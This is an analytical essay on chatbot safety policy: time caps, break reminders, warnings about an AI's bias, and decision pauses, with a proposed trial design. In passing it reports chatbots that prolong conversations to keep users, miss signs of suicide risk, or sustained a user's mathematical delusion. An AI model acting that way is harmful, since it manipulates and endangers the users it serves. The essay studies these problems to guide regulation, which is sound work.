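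Supporters of New York's law hoped that reminding users they are talking to an AI would interrupt a growing attachment. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, state legislator Alex Bores says that people who know this can still start to treat the AI as human, and that the reminder interrupts this process.

Reminders shown at fixed intervals will usually miss the moment when they are needed. If a conversation turns dangerous for 20 minutes at a random point, a reminder every three hours has an 11% chance (20/180) of appearing during those 20 minutes, and a reminder every two hours has a 17% chance. Someone in the middle of an exciting or frightening exchange may also be the least likely to stop for a pop-up.

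The wording of reminders matters too. Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT, so he could have received up to 100 reminders at three-hour intervals. He already knew he was not talking to a human, and a notice saying so would not have addressed his mistake, which was believing that his mathematics was real. Another chatbot's opinion of the theory ended the delusion. A prompt to show the idea to someone outside the conversation might therefore have helped him more, although one case is weak evidence.

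The Chinese rules also require interventions that depend on what the user says or does. When a company detects signs of dependence, it must remind the user that the replies come from an AI. If someone is clearly at risk of suicide, the company must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact. Such interventions could come at the right time, but only if the company recognises the signs. In the tests by Sterna and colleagues, several chatbots took weeks to recognise them or never did.

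Another article of the Chinese rules requires a service to stop promptly when the user asks to leave and prohibits it from prolonging the conversation to keep them there. This could protect people from a persistent AI more directly than a timer, because the freedom to leave is a large part of the difference between a chatbot user and a suspect in custody.

### Reducing total exposure

A cap on each session does little to limit total exposure. Microsoft's original rules limited sessions to five turns, but someone could have ten sessions in a day before reaching the daily cap of 50 turns. At the pace of the large British persuasion experiments, where seven turns took nine minutes, 50 turns would have taken about 64 minutes.

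Reminders are even easier to get around, because they apply only to continuous use. Neither the Californian law nor the Chinese rules define how long a break must be before a new session begins. If ten minutes is enough, someone could chat for 110 minutes between breaks and spend 11 hours out of 12 with a chatbot without reaching the two-hour mark.

Companies may also want shorter sessions without wanting less use overall. OpenAI says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, but also that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Someone who takes every suggested break and returns each evening would count as a success by both measures.

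Splitting the same total time into more sessions, such as an hour spread over six days instead of one sitting, might even make an AI more persuasive. Spaced advertisements change attitudes more than ones shown close together, and each additional claim from an AI seems to add less when the conversation already contains many. No experiment with an AI has established this effect, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that shorter sessions are always safer.

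A daily limit like Character.AI's restricts total time, at least on one service. This could reduce persuasion if the AI argues for something in every session, because people would hear fewer arguments. But the research so far does not show that more contact makes people more susceptible, and in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, frequent users were somewhat harder to persuade. So there is little reason to expect a daily limit to make people better at resisting the arguments they still hear.

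### Pauses when people decide

A pause may work better at the moment of a decision than after a fixed number of hours. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this in *Adjust for Trust* (2026) with 30 science questions. People answered each question, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence level, and could then change their answer. Afterwards, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, and people working without it 67%.

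In one group, whenever someone's trust was above 8, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer and were asked to consider it carefully. At these moments, they were less likely than an uninterrupted group to switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and their decisions were more accurate. In another group, people with low trust waited ten seconds for the AI's answer while a message told them it was thinking. This did not make them better at deciding when to follow the AI's answer.

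The difference suggests that a delay helps when people have something to think about. But the two delays also applied at different levels of trust, and only one came with a request to think carefully. Each group had about 30 people. The pauses could also have changed how often people reached a high level of trust, so the researchers may have compared moments that weren't quite alike.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested explanations in which the AI gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Showing these only when trust was high reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10–23% in experiments with members of the public and with doctors. Showing them every time helped less. In the experiment where the AI was overconfident, people who saw them every time did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them.

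That result suggests that reminders on a fixed schedule may work poorly, because people may stop reading anything they see routinely. But interruptions are hard to time well. The researchers knew when trust was high because they asked people about it after every question. When they tried to infer trust from people's behaviour, their estimates were not accurate enough.

These experiments are about relying on advice, and the AI in the pause experiment made no arguments. They apply best to staff who approve an AI's requests. A ten-second wait before every approval would take 33 minutes of a day with 200 requests, but less than 7 minutes if an automatic check left only 40 for a person. Requiring the wait only for risky actions would take less time and might keep people from treating it as routine.

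### Warning people about the source

The evidence for warning people about an AI's motives or bias is stronger than the evidence for limiting their time with it. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, persuasion fell by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. People's agreement with a mistaken economic belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning, and by 0.86 points with it. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief was 34% without the warning and 22% with it.

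That warning was elaborate and included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party. A lighter version without the photograph still cut persuasion by 23%. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice that language models can be biased and that companies try to correct this. People may therefore need to know which way an AI leans before they argue with it.

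A cap on session length would have to remove a lot of conversation to reduce persuasion as much as the stronger warning does. If persuasion grew in proportion to length, the cap would have to cut a conversation by 28%. But people's opinions seem to move mostly in the first few turns, so it would probably have to cut much more. The warning also takes only a few seconds, and people can keep using the AI afterward.

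The notice in New York's law tells people that they are not talking to a human, but not what the AI might try to persuade them of. It might make them slightly easier to persuade, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think their partner is an AI. Most chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI, so this effect is probably small or absent, but there is no reason to expect the notice to make people argue back more.

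Source warnings can also make people resist good arguments, as this one did when the AI was correcting mistaken beliefs. It also slightly lowered people's trust in chatbots and made them less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced persuasion more while hardly affecting trust, so telling people that an AI could be arguing for one side may be better than telling them it belongs to their opponents. These warnings came just before a short conversation, and they may be much weaker after two hours of conversation or a hundred days of use.

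### What limits cost

A hard cap interrupts useful work. A programmer whose session ends halfway through a problem has to explain it again to a model that no longer has the details. According to Microsoft, most people found what they wanted within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those long conversations could include both people in trouble and people doing long, legitimate projects, and a cap would interrupt both groups.

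People who depend on a chatbot may suffer when they lose it. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at Berkeley warns that some children could harm themselves when Character.AI cuts off their access. The company reduced their hours gradually and gave them lists of other forums and mental health resources. Some risk is plausible, since people in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues became sadder about losing their AI as the end approached. A sudden cut-off during a conversation about suicide would be worse than a planned one, so any cap needs an exception for emergencies or a way to transfer the person to human help.

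Xinhua (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI. Some of these children may have nobody else they want to talk to, and a time limit would not give them anyone to spend their extra free time with.

Reminders are much less burdensome than session limits, but people can learn to dismiss them. Someone who chats for six hours straight every day would see three two-hourly reminders a day, or nearly 1,100 a year. Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve nearly all of its permission requests, and even less is at stake when someone dismisses a reminder to take a break. Reminders could also delay more effective measures if companies treat them as proof that users are protected.

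### An experiment to test a cap

Researchers could test a cap by randomising how long people talk with an AI and, separately, whether the conversation is cleared along the way. Half of the participants would talk with the AI about ordinary subjects for three hours. The other half would stop after 30 minutes and spend the rest of the time on something else, so that everyone finished at the same time of day. In each half, the researchers would clear the conversation every ten minutes for some people and keep it for the others. They would clear it without a pop-up or a pause, so that they could separate the effect of clearing from that of an interruption.

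Everyone would then meet the same new AI, with no record of the earlier session, for either a standard persuasion attempt on a new topic or a neutral conversation. The difference between the two, which measures susceptibility, might look like this in points on a 100-point scale:

| | Conversation kept | Conversation cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours | 9 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 6 |

With this result, long sessions would make people easier to persuade only if the conversation was never cleared. Clearing it would protect people as well as a time limit would, and they could keep working. If both three-hour groups scored 9, the length of the session would be the problem, and clearing the conversation would not make people harder to persuade. The researchers should also score the chatbot's replies during the session, because clearing could make the chatbot safer even if it didn't change how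 easily people were persuaded.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose people's final opinions vary by about 15 points (one standard deviation) after the researchers account for their starting opinions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in susceptibility between long and short sessions, the trial would need about 1,100 people. To detect a 2-point difference, it would need about 7,000, who would spend more than 12,000 hours in total talking to the AI. Testing whether the benefit of clearing depends on session length would take even more people.

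The trial would also need a second stage to show what happens outside the laboratory. For two weeks, participants could use the AI at home, with or without a cap, and those with a cap could start a new session whenever they liked. The researchers would record total time and the length of each session, then repeat the standard persuasion attempt. If people with the cap spent just as long with the AI each day as people without it, any protection would have to come from the breaks or the fresh conversations.
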